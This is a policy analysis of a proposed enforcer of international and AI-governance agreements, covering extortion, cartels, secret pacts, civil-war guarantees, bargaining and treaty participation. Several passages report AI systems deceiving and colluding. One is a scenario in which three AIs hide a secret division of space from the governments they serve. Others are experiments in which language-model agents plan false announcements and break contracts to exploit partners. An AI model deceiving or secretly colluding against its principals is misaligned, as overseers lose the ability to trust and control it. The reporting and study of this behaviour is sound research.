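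Suppose state X could wreck state Y's power grid. Y would lose 50, and X would lose 5 in trade. X demands 30. Without a guarantor, Y can refuse, because X would then lose 5 by attacking and gain nothing. Now suppose X pledges to forfeit 10 to the guarantor if Y refuses and X doesn't attack. After a refusal, X would lose 5 by attacking and 10 by holding back, so it would attack. Y therefore pays the 30. The guarantor never has to collect the 10, just as it never has to punish anyone in the table of payoffs.

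In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä writes that better means of commitment would stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but also make threats more effective. Leskelä thinks threats may be harder to back with commitments, though, because complicated commitments take work to verify. A trading partner will gladly do that work, but the target of a threat can refuse to. The exception is crude automatic devices, which work well for destructive threats but poorly for complex contracts.

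A guarantor would weaken that protection. Once everyone knew that the guarantor always enforced what it accepted, Y would need to hear only that it had accepted X's pledge. Leskelä suggests building in rules against extortion. The proposal is for a different institution, an arbitrator that checks whether AI systems mean what they promise, but it would work for a guarantor too. Most participants should want such rules, since extortion destroys value on average. Human law already has them, so a kidnapper cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody pays.

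A rule that accepts only mutual agreements would exclude X's pledge, because nobody else has accepted it. But X could get around the rule by signing a contract with a third party, Z. X would owe Z 10 if Y refused to pay and X did not attack, and Z would get a share of whatever Y paid. Both would sign freely and gain from the contract.

The enforcer could require the signature of everyone an agreement threatens. This would exclude agreements to extort outsiders, but it would also exclude defensive alliances, because a promise to fight anyone who invades an ally threatens outsiders. To accept alliances and reject extortion, the enforcer has to distinguish punishing an attack from punishing a refusal to pay. That is easy for an invasion and a ransom. It is much harder for a pact to bomb any data centre that exceeds a compute cap in a country that never accepted the cap, because the signers would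 call the bombing self-defence and the country would call it extortion.

Sometimes the victim of an agreement is one of its signatories. In January 1981 the United States reached agreements with Iran to free American hostages. Rasmussen recounts that Justice Department lawyers advised that the agreements were probably void because of coercion, but President Reagan honoured them anyway. A guarantor that enforced the agreements would have made hostage-taking more profitable. But if everyone had known that the guarantor would not enforce them, Iran would have had more reason to demand everything it wanted before releasing anyone.

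A party that can make binding promises may face demands to make them. Schelling gave the example of the secret ballot. Because voters cannot prove how they voted, they cannot sell their votes, and nobody gains by intimidating them.

Patell and Guest raise this worry while looking for ways the United States could assure rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. For example, it might keep many of its chips in another jurisdiction, which could seize them if the United States broke its word. But if the United States could bind itself in this way, rivals might try to force other promises out of it. Patell and Guest consider respect for sovereignty a reasonable demand, but expect that other demands would be unreasonable.

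One suggestion is that researchers focus on commitment methods that work only for reasonable demands. For example, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks helps a state promise not to strike first, but it doesn't help the state promise half its mining revenue. An enforcer that can accept any written agreement has no such limit, so its validity rule would have to exclude unreasonable demands, and someone would have to decide which demands are unreasonable.

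### Harm to people who did not sign

An enforcer that examined only the signers' consent would have upheld the secret protocol of August 1939, in which Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland and much of the Baltic region between them. Neither had forced the other to sign, and each expected to gain.

Under Article 34 of the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. That rule would not have protected Poland, because the protocol needed only each signer's promise to stay out of the other's share. Article 53 would void such a treaty today, because aggressive war breaches a peremptory norm. Rasmussen notes that when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves in the eighteenth century, observers were shocked but did not question that it was legal.

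But a ban on all harm to outsiders would void nearly every agreement. For example, the ten states' treaty harms any outsider that hoped to buy a model more powerful than the cap allows. The rule therefore needs a threshold, such as "grave" harm, and a way to compare the harm with the benefits.

An agreement among AI developers shows how difficult that comparison can be. Suppose four companies make nearly all the most capable models, and each spends $20 billion a year on training, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other three. They agree to train no larger models for two years, saying they need the time for safety research. Each company would save $40 billion without losing customers to the others. They would therefore profit from the agreement even if larger models were perfectly safe, so their wanting it is no evidence of danger.

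Such pacts may violate competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. However, EU law exempts some agreements that bring technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

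Many cartels collapse because their members cannot sue one another for cheating, so each is tempted to undercut the rest. This is the same commitment problem, but solving it here would hurt customers. A guarantor that enforced the pause without considering its purpose could be very effective at holding a cartel together. To take the purpose into account, it would have to estimate how dangerous larger models are and how much delay that danger justifies, which is most of what people argue about in AI policy.

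The enforcer could avoid judging pacts between competitors itself by requiring governments to approve them. Elected officials would then make the choice, which fits the proposal. But the governments that regulate the four companies also tax their profits, and many of the customers live elsewhere, so these governments might approve pacts that raise profits at the expense of customers abroad.

### Rulers and secret deals

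Governments do not always represent their people. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their state without showing any special authority. If a state's officials had no power under its own law to make a treaty, Article 46 lets the state out of it only if the violation was obvious and concerned a fundamental rule of that law. These rules let other states rely on a signature, but they do not require the signer to represent the state's people.

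The philosopher Thomas Pogge has argued that such rules reward people who seize power, because whoever controls a country can borrow in its name and sell its resources. A guarantor would raise the reward. The ruler of one of the eight smaller states could sell the country's share of AI benefits for the next fifty years in return for protection today. Buyers would offer more than they do now, because a later government could not cancel the sale.

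Rulers can also make agreements against their own subjects. In the Troppau Protocol of 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to reverse revolutions that threatened other states, by force if necessary. The next year an Austrian army ended constitutional government in Naples. If a reliable enforcer had been bound to uphold the protocol, the revolutionaries of 1848 would have had to defeat that enforcer as well as their own rulers.

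The enforcer could require every state that signs an agreement to hold free elections. This would protect many populations, but it would also exclude China and so rule out the most important agreement, a treaty between the United States and China. Without the requirement, the enforcer would treat a dictator's signature as the country's consent.

Secrecy makes it easier to betray people who have no say in an agreement. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the three AIs build a second, hidden agreement into Consensus-1 that divides up outer space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Only the highest levels of the American government know about it, and China's rulers learn that the AIs have betrayed them only when they lose power.

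Threats also affect how space is divided. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, but they have biological weapons, and Elara-3 cares about the people who would die. The two AIs therefore get three quarters of space. A guarantor told to enforce any agreement the negotiators accepted would enforce this one.

The simplest protection is for the enforcer to enforce only agreements that the parties have published. The UN Charter contains a weaker version of this rule, under which a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN body. Publishing the hidden agreement in the scenario would probably have made it fail, and war was the likely alternative to that agreement.

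Some secret promises have also done good. To help end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States privately assured the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, handed back a Soviet letter that put the understanding in writing. An enforcer that required agreements to be public could not have backed that promise, though the United States kept it without one.

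### Comparing three rules

Under a thin rule, the enforcer would accept any signed agreement. A procedural rule would require the parties to publish and ratify the agreement, and would exclude signatures obtained by armed force. A substantive rule would exclude agreements that gravely harm outsiders. The table applies each rule separately.

| Agreement | Thin rule | Procedural rule | Substantive rule |
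|---|---|---|---|
| Peace treaty that an invader imposes | Enforce | Void | Enforce if only the signers lose by it |
| Trade deal signed under threat of tariffs | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce unless it gravely harms a third country |
| Pact to divide a third country | Enforce | Enforce if public and ratified | Void |
| Developers' two-year pause in training | Enforce | Enforce if public and the companies' boards approve | Depends on how dangerous training is |
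| Rulers' pact to put down revolutions | Enforce | Enforce if obedient parliaments ratify it | Void if the rulers' own subjects count as outsiders |
| Secret division of space | Enforce | Void | Void if losing most of space is a grave harm |

The thin rule leaves the guarantor the least to decide. The guarantor would still have to determine who can sign for a state and what to do when a state has promised the same chips to two others. But adopting the rule is itself a large policy choice, because the guarantor would then enforce whatever terms the strongest party can get.

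Most questions under the procedural rule are factual. The guarantor can check whether a text is public and whether a legislature voted for it. It needs judgment to decide who started a war, or whether a threat led directly enough to a signature. The line between armed force and economic pressure is also a policy choice, but negotiators drew it in 1969, and the states that set up the guarantor could draw a different one before any dispute arose.

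The substantive rule requires by far the most judgment. To apply it, the guarantor has to decide who counts as an outsider, how the agreement will affect them, and how much harm is too much. A short list of forbidden purposes, such as conquest, genocide and slavery, would remove much of this work. But the list would not mention pauses in AI training, so the guarantor would enforce the developers' pact even if it was a cartel.

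The procedural rule combined with a short list is probably the best of these options for a guarantor that is supposed to avoid making policy. Under it, the guarantor would reject the invader's treaty, the partition and the secret division of space. It would also enforce the tariff deal, the 89–11 split and, unless the list covered it, the rulers' pact against revolutions. Supporters of the proposal would have to accept that the guarantor would sometimes hold people to unjust agreements they might otherwise have escaped.

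Even this rule would contain goals that do not come from the parties to a particular agreement. If two states freely signed a pact that the founders' list forbade, the enforcer would refuse to enforce it. The same limit would apply to every later party, including states that had no say in the list.

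## How certain enforcement changes what parties agree to

Once the guarantor has a validity rule, governments know before they negotiate that any agreement it accepts will bind them. A state may then sign a treaty it would otherwise have thought too risky, or refuse one it would have signed if it could have quietly broken it later.

### Civil wars with and without a guarantee

In Fearon's 1995 account of war, a settlement that both sides prefer can fail because they cannot commit to it, or because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. A guarantor deals with the first problem. With one in place, the declining state in the earlier example could have believed its rising rival's promise to keep to an even split.

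The best historical evidence comes from civil wars, where the commitment problem is unusually severe. Two states that make peace can both keep their armies, but the two sides in a civil war usually have to merge theirs, and a side that has disarmed can neither enforce the deal nor survive an attack. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) reported that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars.

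Walter examined 41 civil wars from that period and counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years. A guarantee meant that an outside power had promised to protect the two sides while they carried out the treaty. The weakest guarantees were public promises by a foreign leader, and the strongest came with at least 10,000 troops.

| | Settled | Fought to a decisive victory |
|---|---|---|
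| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Formal talks, no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No formal talks | 0 | 24 |

The two wars that ended without a guarantee were in Colombia and Yemen, where the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband. In Rhodesia, the rebels signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops to stay until a new government was in place. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, government jobs and police drawn mostly from their own people, but no outside power guaranteed the offer and the war continued.

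One criticism is that outside powers may offer guarantees only where peace is already likely. Walter tested this by looking only at the 17 wars with formal talks, and the correlation between guarantees and settlement fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.78. Walter also checked whether the two sides made peace as soon as they had resolved their grievances. They did not in Uganda, where the government and rebels agreed in December 1985 on a joint army and a shared military council. They had no outside guarantee, and the rebels went on to win the war.

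These tests only partly answer the criticism, because an outside power could still pick the most promising of the 17 sets of talks. Six guaranteed settlements is also a very small sample. Two of them involved more than 10,000 foreign troops, and Walter concedes that a force that large blurs the line between guaranteeing a peace and imposing one. One of those two was Lebanon in 1976, where fighting resumed and lasted until 1990. Outside troops also do not ensure success. United Nations peacekeepers were in Rwanda when its 1993 peace agreement collapsed into genocide in 1994.

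Guarantees may also affect what the parties write into their treaties. In Sudan in 1972, the only guarantee was a promise from the Ethiopian emperor, and the treaty gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the United States had about 14,000 troops there, and the agreement provided for little more than a four-man coalition cabinet. The sample is too small to show what caused this pattern. But if parties do write fewer safeguards of their own when they have a strong guarantor, its failure will do them more harm.

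Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers the years to 1992. In it, 62 per cent of civil-war negotiations led to a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of those bargains. Walter argues that peace depends on more than guarantees, because the two sides must first be willing to talk and then agree on terms. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a guarantee helps parties carry out a deal, but much weaker evidence that it helps them reach one.

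### Longer agreements and harder bargaining

Certain enforcement could make a deal harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states have more reason to bargain hard over the terms of an agreement if those terms will bind them for longer.

Suppose the ten states have settled everything in their treaty except how much the two large states will pay the eight smaller ones. The large states want to pay 5 points a year and the smaller ones want 6. Either side can hold out for the figure it prefers, but it loses 5 points in delayed benefits if it does.

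| | Two-year treaty | Fifty-year treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of getting one more point each year | 2 | 50 |
| Cost of holding out | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success needed to justify holding out | No chance is high enough | More than 10 per cent |

Under the two-year treaty, a side would lose more by holding out than it could gain by getting its way, so either side would rather concede. Holding out makes sense under the fifty-year treaty for any side with more than a one-in-ten chance of getting its way. Both sides may think they have that chance, in which case both hold out and both bear the resulting losses.

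Now suppose the treaty is meant to last fifty years but has no guarantor, and everyone expects it to collapse after about four. The extra point is then worth only 4, less than what a party would lose by holding out, so the parties settle quickly. A guarantor that made the treaty certain to last would raise the point's value to 50 and could start a long dispute over the same one-point difference.

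Fearon's model treats such a dispute as a war of attrition, in which two states wait for each other to concede. Let *D* be the yearly difference between the two possible deals, on a scale where the total yearly benefit of cooperation is 1. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what each year without a deal costs the two states, and let *r* be the rate at which they discount the future. If they do not agree at once, the average wait in years is:

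*D* ÷ [*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)]

If *D* is 1 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal, the average wait is 1 ÷ 10*r* years, which is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent and five years at 2 per cent. States discount future benefits partly out of impatience and partly because a change of government or pressure at home might end the deal. A guarantor that removed some of those risks would lower the rate and lengthen the wait.

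Trade negotiations fit this account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their important concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. In the next big dispute over farm subsidies, the United States and the European Community let one deadline after another pass. Fearon thinks both sides bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to hold. He also quotes a 1955 memo in which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return.

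When states expect no agreement to hold, by contrast, they have little reason to argue over terms, and may sign something vague or use the talks for publicity. This could be one reason the White House accord of September 2026 had no penalties and little detail.

Fearon's result is limited because the model allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can usually split the difference. When negotiators can make any offer, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement if they know each other's costs, but allow both quick settlements and long delays if they don't. The comparisons with history are also rough. Border disputes last longer than negotiations over a single currency intervention, but they differ in many other ways.

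The parties could shorten the treaty or add escape clauses, which would lower the stakes but also give up some of the certainty they wanted from a guarantor. They could also use the guarantor to make a deadline believable. For example, they might agree that if they have not settled the payments by June, the guarantor will refuse to enforce any payment deal for five years. This would press both sides to concede, but it could leave them with no enforceable payment deal. They would have to agree on the deadline first, and the side that could wait longer would want a later one.

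### Whether states would promise more or less

States keep most of their treaties without a guarantor. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned whether this shows that states do not need one. They argued that compliance is often high because states have promised little that they would not have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. Deeper agreements generally give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement.

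If no developer plans to use more than 10²⁸ operations, every developer will comply with a cap of 10³⁰, but the cap will achieve nothing. A cap of 10²⁶ would change what developers do, and some would look for ways around it. A guarantor might therefore leave the rate of compliance roughly where it is today and still be very useful, because states could risk promising larger changes in what they do.

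Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of the rival "managerial" school, argued that governments would not work so hard to negotiate treaties unless they expected the treaties to constrain all parties. In their view, most breaches come from unclear terms, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a country's practices, so the remedy is usually to clarify the rule or help the state comply. If a developer in one of the ten states merged two models because it thought the cap allowed this, a clearer definition would do more good than a fine.

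Downs, Rocke and Barsoom point out that American-Soviet arms agreements did little to change either side's weapons programmes. Fearon replies that this does not show that weak enforcement was to blame. If only the fear of cheating had kept the two governments from deeper cuts they badly wanted, their leaders should have been frustrated and eager for better verification. But in the 1950s, many American officials thought an arms race served their country better than any agreement they could get, so a guarantor would have had no agreement to enforce.

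Both schools may be right about different treaties. Better management may be enough when states have little to gain by cheating, but a cap that stopped a state from building a decisive weapon would be about as deep as a treaty can be. The case for a guarantor is therefore stronger for AI than the general record of compliance suggests.

Certain enforcement could also make governments promise less. Suppose a treaty gains a government 3 points a year in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year an emergency means that complying would lose it 50 points. If the government expects to break the treaty in the emergency without being punished, it expects to gain 27 points over the decade, so it signs. If a guarantor will make it comply, it expects to lose 23 points, so it refuses. Some treaties probably exist today only because governments think they could break them in a crisis without being punished.

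### What the parties do not know about each other

A guarantor does not remove private information, the other main cause of war in Fearon's 1995 account. In the earlier example, two equal states dispute something worth 100 and would each lose 10 in a war. If each believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war and will accept nothing less. No division of the 100 gives both states 55, however reliably the guarantor would enforce it. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely in conflicts with AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

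The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can block good deals even if everyone keeps their word. In their theorem, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. If nobody can force them to trade and no outsider adds money, no way of bargaining can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

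Suppose one state wants to pay another to pause its AI training. The cost to the second state and the benefit to the first are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points. If the pause would cost the second state 20, it has a reason to claim 40, since it might then get a higher payment. The first state has a similar reason to understate the benefit. Under the best possible bargaining procedure, they agree only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25 points, so about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals fail.

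The deals that fail are the least valuable ones, so the two states still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. A guarantor cannot recover the rest just by enforcing agreements. It would need to find out what the pause was really worth to each side, perhaps by reading their internal papers, which few governments would show to anyone during a negotiation. A guarantor that knew both figures would also know which prices both sides would accept, and choosing one of them would be a policy judgment.

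### Promises that undercut a better deal

Even states that know everything about each other can misuse binding promises. In 2005 the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied games in which each player can promise the others payments that depend on what everyone does. They found that these promises need not lead to the best joint outcome, even if every promise is certain to be kept.

One change to the payoff table for the arms race shows why. Suppose a state racing alone gets 5 points instead of 4, while its restrained rival still gets 0. Mutual restraint is still the best joint outcome, with 3 points for each state and a total of 6. But state A can promise to pay state B slightly more than 1 point if A races and B holds back. A will then race, and B does slightly better by holding back and taking the payment than by racing too, which would give it 1 point. A ends up with almost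 4 points, more than it would get from mutual restraint.

B can make the same promise to A. If B has instead promised payments that reward mutual restraint, A can cancel their effect by promising to hand the same sums back. Each state can therefore get almost 4 points through its own promises. Mutual restraint produces only 6 points in total, so it cannot give both states that much. So no set of promises that leads both states to hold back is stable.

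The trouble arises because each state can bind itself alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which a contract takes effect only if the players accept it. A guarantor could adopt the same rule, which would also exclude the simplest pledges to carry out a threat. Whether binding promises help therefore depends partly on what kinds of promise the guarantor accepts.

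### AI agents that can bind themselves

Experiments with language models offer a more direct test, since researchers can give the same agents the same problem with and without an enforcer. When nobody enforces their announcements, the agents often break them. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six games over ten rounds. Each agent made a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches before making the announcements. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

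Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of helping agents cooperate. They tested six models in four games in which each player does better by acting selfishly, even though everyone would gain if all cooperated. In one version, the agents proposed contracts that moved points between players depending on what each did, voted on the proposals, and then chose whether to accept the winning contract. In another, they could let a mediator act for them according to a plan that everyone had seen. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved.

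| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One game, no help | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Binding contract | 80% |

This is good evidence that binding contracts can produce cooperation among selfish agents. The contracts made the group better off, but they also let some agents get much better terms than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114 per cent of what it would have gained if everyone had cooperated, while the older GPT-4o earned 45 per cent.

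The researchers then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Contracts and mediators both rose to almost 100 per cent, but so did repeated games with the same partner, which have no enforcer. A guarantor may therefore offer less advantage to capable parties that expect to keep dealing with each other. A guarantor would matter more if a lead in AI were decisive.

The agents in these games knew exactly what every outcome was worth, and the software carried out every contract perfectly. Even then, the agents could all reject the contract and act selfishly, and no single agent would have a reason to do otherwise.

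Negotiating is harder when one side needs the deal more. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a board game in which players pay coloured chips to cross coloured squares. On half of the 80 boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The models did poorly on these unequal boards. In some versions of the game, they could sign contracts before play, and the software then moved the promised chips or points automatically. The researchers found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. The weaker player could offer a share of its final score in return for help, a promise the stronger player would have had no reason to believe without a contract.

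AI agents can also write bad contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. When prices and deliveries were predictable, the agents usually agreed on terms that helped both sides. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings agreed on such terms, and a simple bargaining rule did better than the models. The agents rarely wrote clauses for things that might go wrong unless the researchers told them to.

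Nothing forced these agents to keep their contracts, and they broke them to exploit cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the agents not to, or described institutions that would penalise a breach, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned considerably less. Some of that loss may be the profit they had made by cheating. But perfect enforcement would not have improved the contracts' terms, and it could have held a supplier to deliveries that spoilage had made impossible.

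Enforcement of this kind is becoming practical for software agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action complies with a signed contract. The system blocks any action whose proof fails. This gives a buyer strong protection against a dishonest agent but none against bad terms in the contract itself.

States would face the same difficulty with higher stakes. A guarantor could assure the eight smaller states that the promised benefits would arrive, which might persuade them to sign. But it could not tell them whether 5 points a year was fair compensation for giving up their chance to catch up. If the ten states deadlocked over that figure, they would be tempted to ask the guarantor to suggest one.

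Even a nonbinding suggestion from the guarantor would strongly influence the talks. If it proposed 5.4, each side would expect the other to settle for 5.4 and would find it hard to hold out for another figure. Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. The parties would still sign freely, but the guarantor would have chosen how to divide the gains. They could avoid this by drawing lots between their final offers or asking a human mediator to name the figure. A guarantor that makes no policy would have to decline any request to suggest a figure and let the talks fail.

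## When some states or developers refuse to join

Talks can also fail because some governments stay away. A guarantor can enforce the promises a state makes but cannot compel it to make any, and a state that benefits from other states' promises may prefer to make none of its own.

### Letting others pay

According to the Coase theorem, people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if agreements cost nothing to make and enforce. The theorem seems to favour the proposal, since a perfect guarantor would take care of enforcement. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997), Dixit and Olson objected that this reasoning overlooks the decision to take part. If agreement is truly voluntary, each party first makes that decision alone, and only those that join then bargain.

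Suppose ten states want to end a dangerous kind of AI training by paying the few companies capable of it to stop. The payments total 10 points, split equally among the states that sign the agreement. Ending the training is worth 3 points to each state, whether or not it signs.

| Number of signers | Each signer's gain after paying | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33, so they abandon the ban | 0 |
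| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1.57 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | no outsiders |

Four signers are enough to sustain the ban. None of them wants to leave, because the remaining three would drop the ban and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to become the fifth signer, because it would get 1 point instead of 3. The guarantor can make all four signers pay in full, but the six outsiders will still get six times as much as the signers.

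If the ten states are alike, nothing tells them which four should sign. Suppose each joins with the same probability, without knowing what the others will do. A state gains 0.5 by joining if exactly three of the other nine have joined, because it then makes the ban possible. If *k* others have joined and *k* is four or more, the ban would have happened anyway, and joining costs the state its share of 10 ÷ (*k* + 1). Let *P*(*k*) be the chance that exactly *k* of the other nine join. A state is indifferent between joining and staying out when:

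0.5 × *P*(3) = the sum, for *k* from 4 to 9, of *P*(*k*) × 10 ÷ (*k* + 1)

This holds when each state joins with a probability of about 0.13. The chance that at least four of the ten join is then about 3 per cent, and each state can expect about 0.06 points, compared with 2 if all ten signed. If just attending the talks lowers a state's score by 0.01 points, joining is not worthwhile at any probability and no state attends.

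Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their own model ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs upset the efficient one. They therefore outlined a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency. Later economists have wondered why the players could not just coordinate on a good outcome. Governments talk to one another before they decide, and they know which states are rich or have led such efforts before, so 3 per cent is probably too pessimistic, although the incentive to be one of the six remains.

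*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) assumes that every country keeps every treaty it signs, which is what a perfect guarantor would ensure. In one example with five countries, each country that restrains itself loses 4 points but gives every country, including itself, 3 points. If all five do so, each gains 11 points. But only two countries sign, because a third would get 5 points by signing and 6 by staying out. The two signers gain 2 points each, and the three outsiders gain 6 each.

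In this model, if restraint costs a country *c* and is worth *d* to every country, a group of *k* signers gains by restraining itself only if *dk* is greater than *c*. Membership stops growing at the first whole number above *c* ÷ *d*, because the group will then restrain itself whether or not anyone else joins. With 150 countries and the same costs, there would still be only two signers, although universal restraint would be worth 446 points to each country. If restraint cost 149 points and was worth 1, all 150 would sign, but each would gain only 1 point. Barrett concludes that treaties can attract every country only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

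Barrett suggests that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom may be right that states rarely cooperate deeply but wrong that weak enforcement is the cause. If states can stay out of an agreement and still benefit from it, even a perfect enforcer will not make them promise more.

Barrett's model assumes that all countries are identical, but very few states can train the most capable AI models. The small number helps, because when the model has only two countries, both always sign. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found something similar in a broader model of negotiation. Two parties always reach an efficient agreement, but three or more sometimes cannot if they are free to stay out of the negotiations. A limit that needed only the United States and China would therefore largely avoid this problem, but the problem would get worse as more states became able to train such models.

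### An experiment on joining

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people would voluntarily put themselves under an enforcer that had no power over anyone who stayed out. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. In one version, each point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points, so the contributor had a net loss of 0.6 points and the group had a net gain of 0.6.

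Before contributing, the players said whether they wanted to join an organisation that would make its members contribute all their points. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation formed only if they all then approved it. Its members split a cost of 2 points. Everyone else could keep their points and still collect from the fund.

Groups with three volunteers went ahead only 23 per cent of the time, although players who cared only about their own points in that round should have accepted. An organisation of three would have given each member about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and would have given the outsider 44. Groups with four volunteers went ahead 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds. In a second version, the fund paid 0.65 per point, so even two members could gain. Groups with two or three volunteers still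 went ahead less than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for groups with four.

In the first version, the option to set up an enforcer raised average contributions from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the second version, they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be due to chance. When groups in the second version failed to set up an enforcer, they contributed 8.5 points on average, less than the 12.4 from groups that never had the option. This is weak evidence that a failed attempt can leave people less cooperative than no attempt.

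Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness. The players also stayed with the same partners, so some may have refused to make the fourth player join next time. Governments might refuse for either reason. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think it would succeed without the Americans. The four signers in the ban example might therefore refuse a half-point gain if it meant giving 3 points to each of six others.

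### Getting holdouts to sign

One remedy is a clause that puts the treaty into effect only if all ten states sign. Each state then chooses between 2 points with the treaty and nothing without it, so all of them should sign. The treaty between A and B in the arms race relied on a clause like this.

But if the tenth state refuses anyway, the other nine can write a new treaty without the clause and gain 1.89 each. The tenth state foresees this and expects 3 points for refusing, so it refuses. In Barrett's model, too, signers always do what is best for them once they know who has joined. If they could commit not to reconsider, universal membership would always be possible.

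A guarantor could supply that commitment. The nine would first sign a pledge not to ban this training without the tenth state, and the guarantor would hold them to it even if they all wanted to drop it. This would be an unusual role for a system meant to uphold what the parties want. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent. A guarantor that followed this rule would release the nine if they all asked, so the tenth state would know the clause was a bluff. If the guarantor refused to release them and the tenth state never signed, there would be no ban, even though nine of the ten governments wanted one.

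A lower threshold reduces that danger but still lets each state whose signature is needed demand concessions in return for signing. The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until a substantial number of countries had ratified it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recounts that after the United States announced it would stay out, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon that their land and forests absorbed. They ratified the treaty after getting this credit, which reduced the treaty's benefit to the climate.

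States can also pay reluctant ones to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a fund that covers poorer countries' costs of complying. Richer countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. Payments work well when a state would really lose by joining. Suppose the ban on dangerous training is worth only 0.5 points to one of the ten states, and its equal share of the cost is 1 point. It would refuse to join, but the other nine could cover its share by paying 1.11 points each instead of 1. But every state would like to be the one that pays nothing, and the guarantor cannot see how much each government values the ban.

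### Trade limits on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, the threat was enough that members never had to carry it out. Countries believed the threat because the ban also served members' own interests, by stopping production from moving to non-members.

Suppose the signers of the training ban adopt trade limits that take 1.5 points from each outsider and almost nothing from the signers. An outsider now gets 1.5 points instead of 3. The fifth signer would get 1 and the sixth 1.33, so neither would join on those figures alone. The seventh would get 1.57, which is more than it would get outside, and each later signer would get even more. The treaty might therefore stop growing at four members, but if it reached six, the rest would follow. A clause delaying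 the treaty until seven states had signed would help them start together, without the guarantor having to stop willing states from going ahead. Barrett's earlier paper suggests that most such clauses serve this purpose, since treaties usually end up with more members than the clause requires.

Trade restrictions suit AI chips in some ways. A member that stops selling chips to an outsider loses a customer, but it also makes a forbidden training run harder. Banning everything made with the help of a forbidden model would be much harder. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol planned a similar ban on goods made using ozone-depleting chemicals, but dropped it when experts judged it impracticable. Limits on chip sales would also have little effect on a state that could make its own chips.

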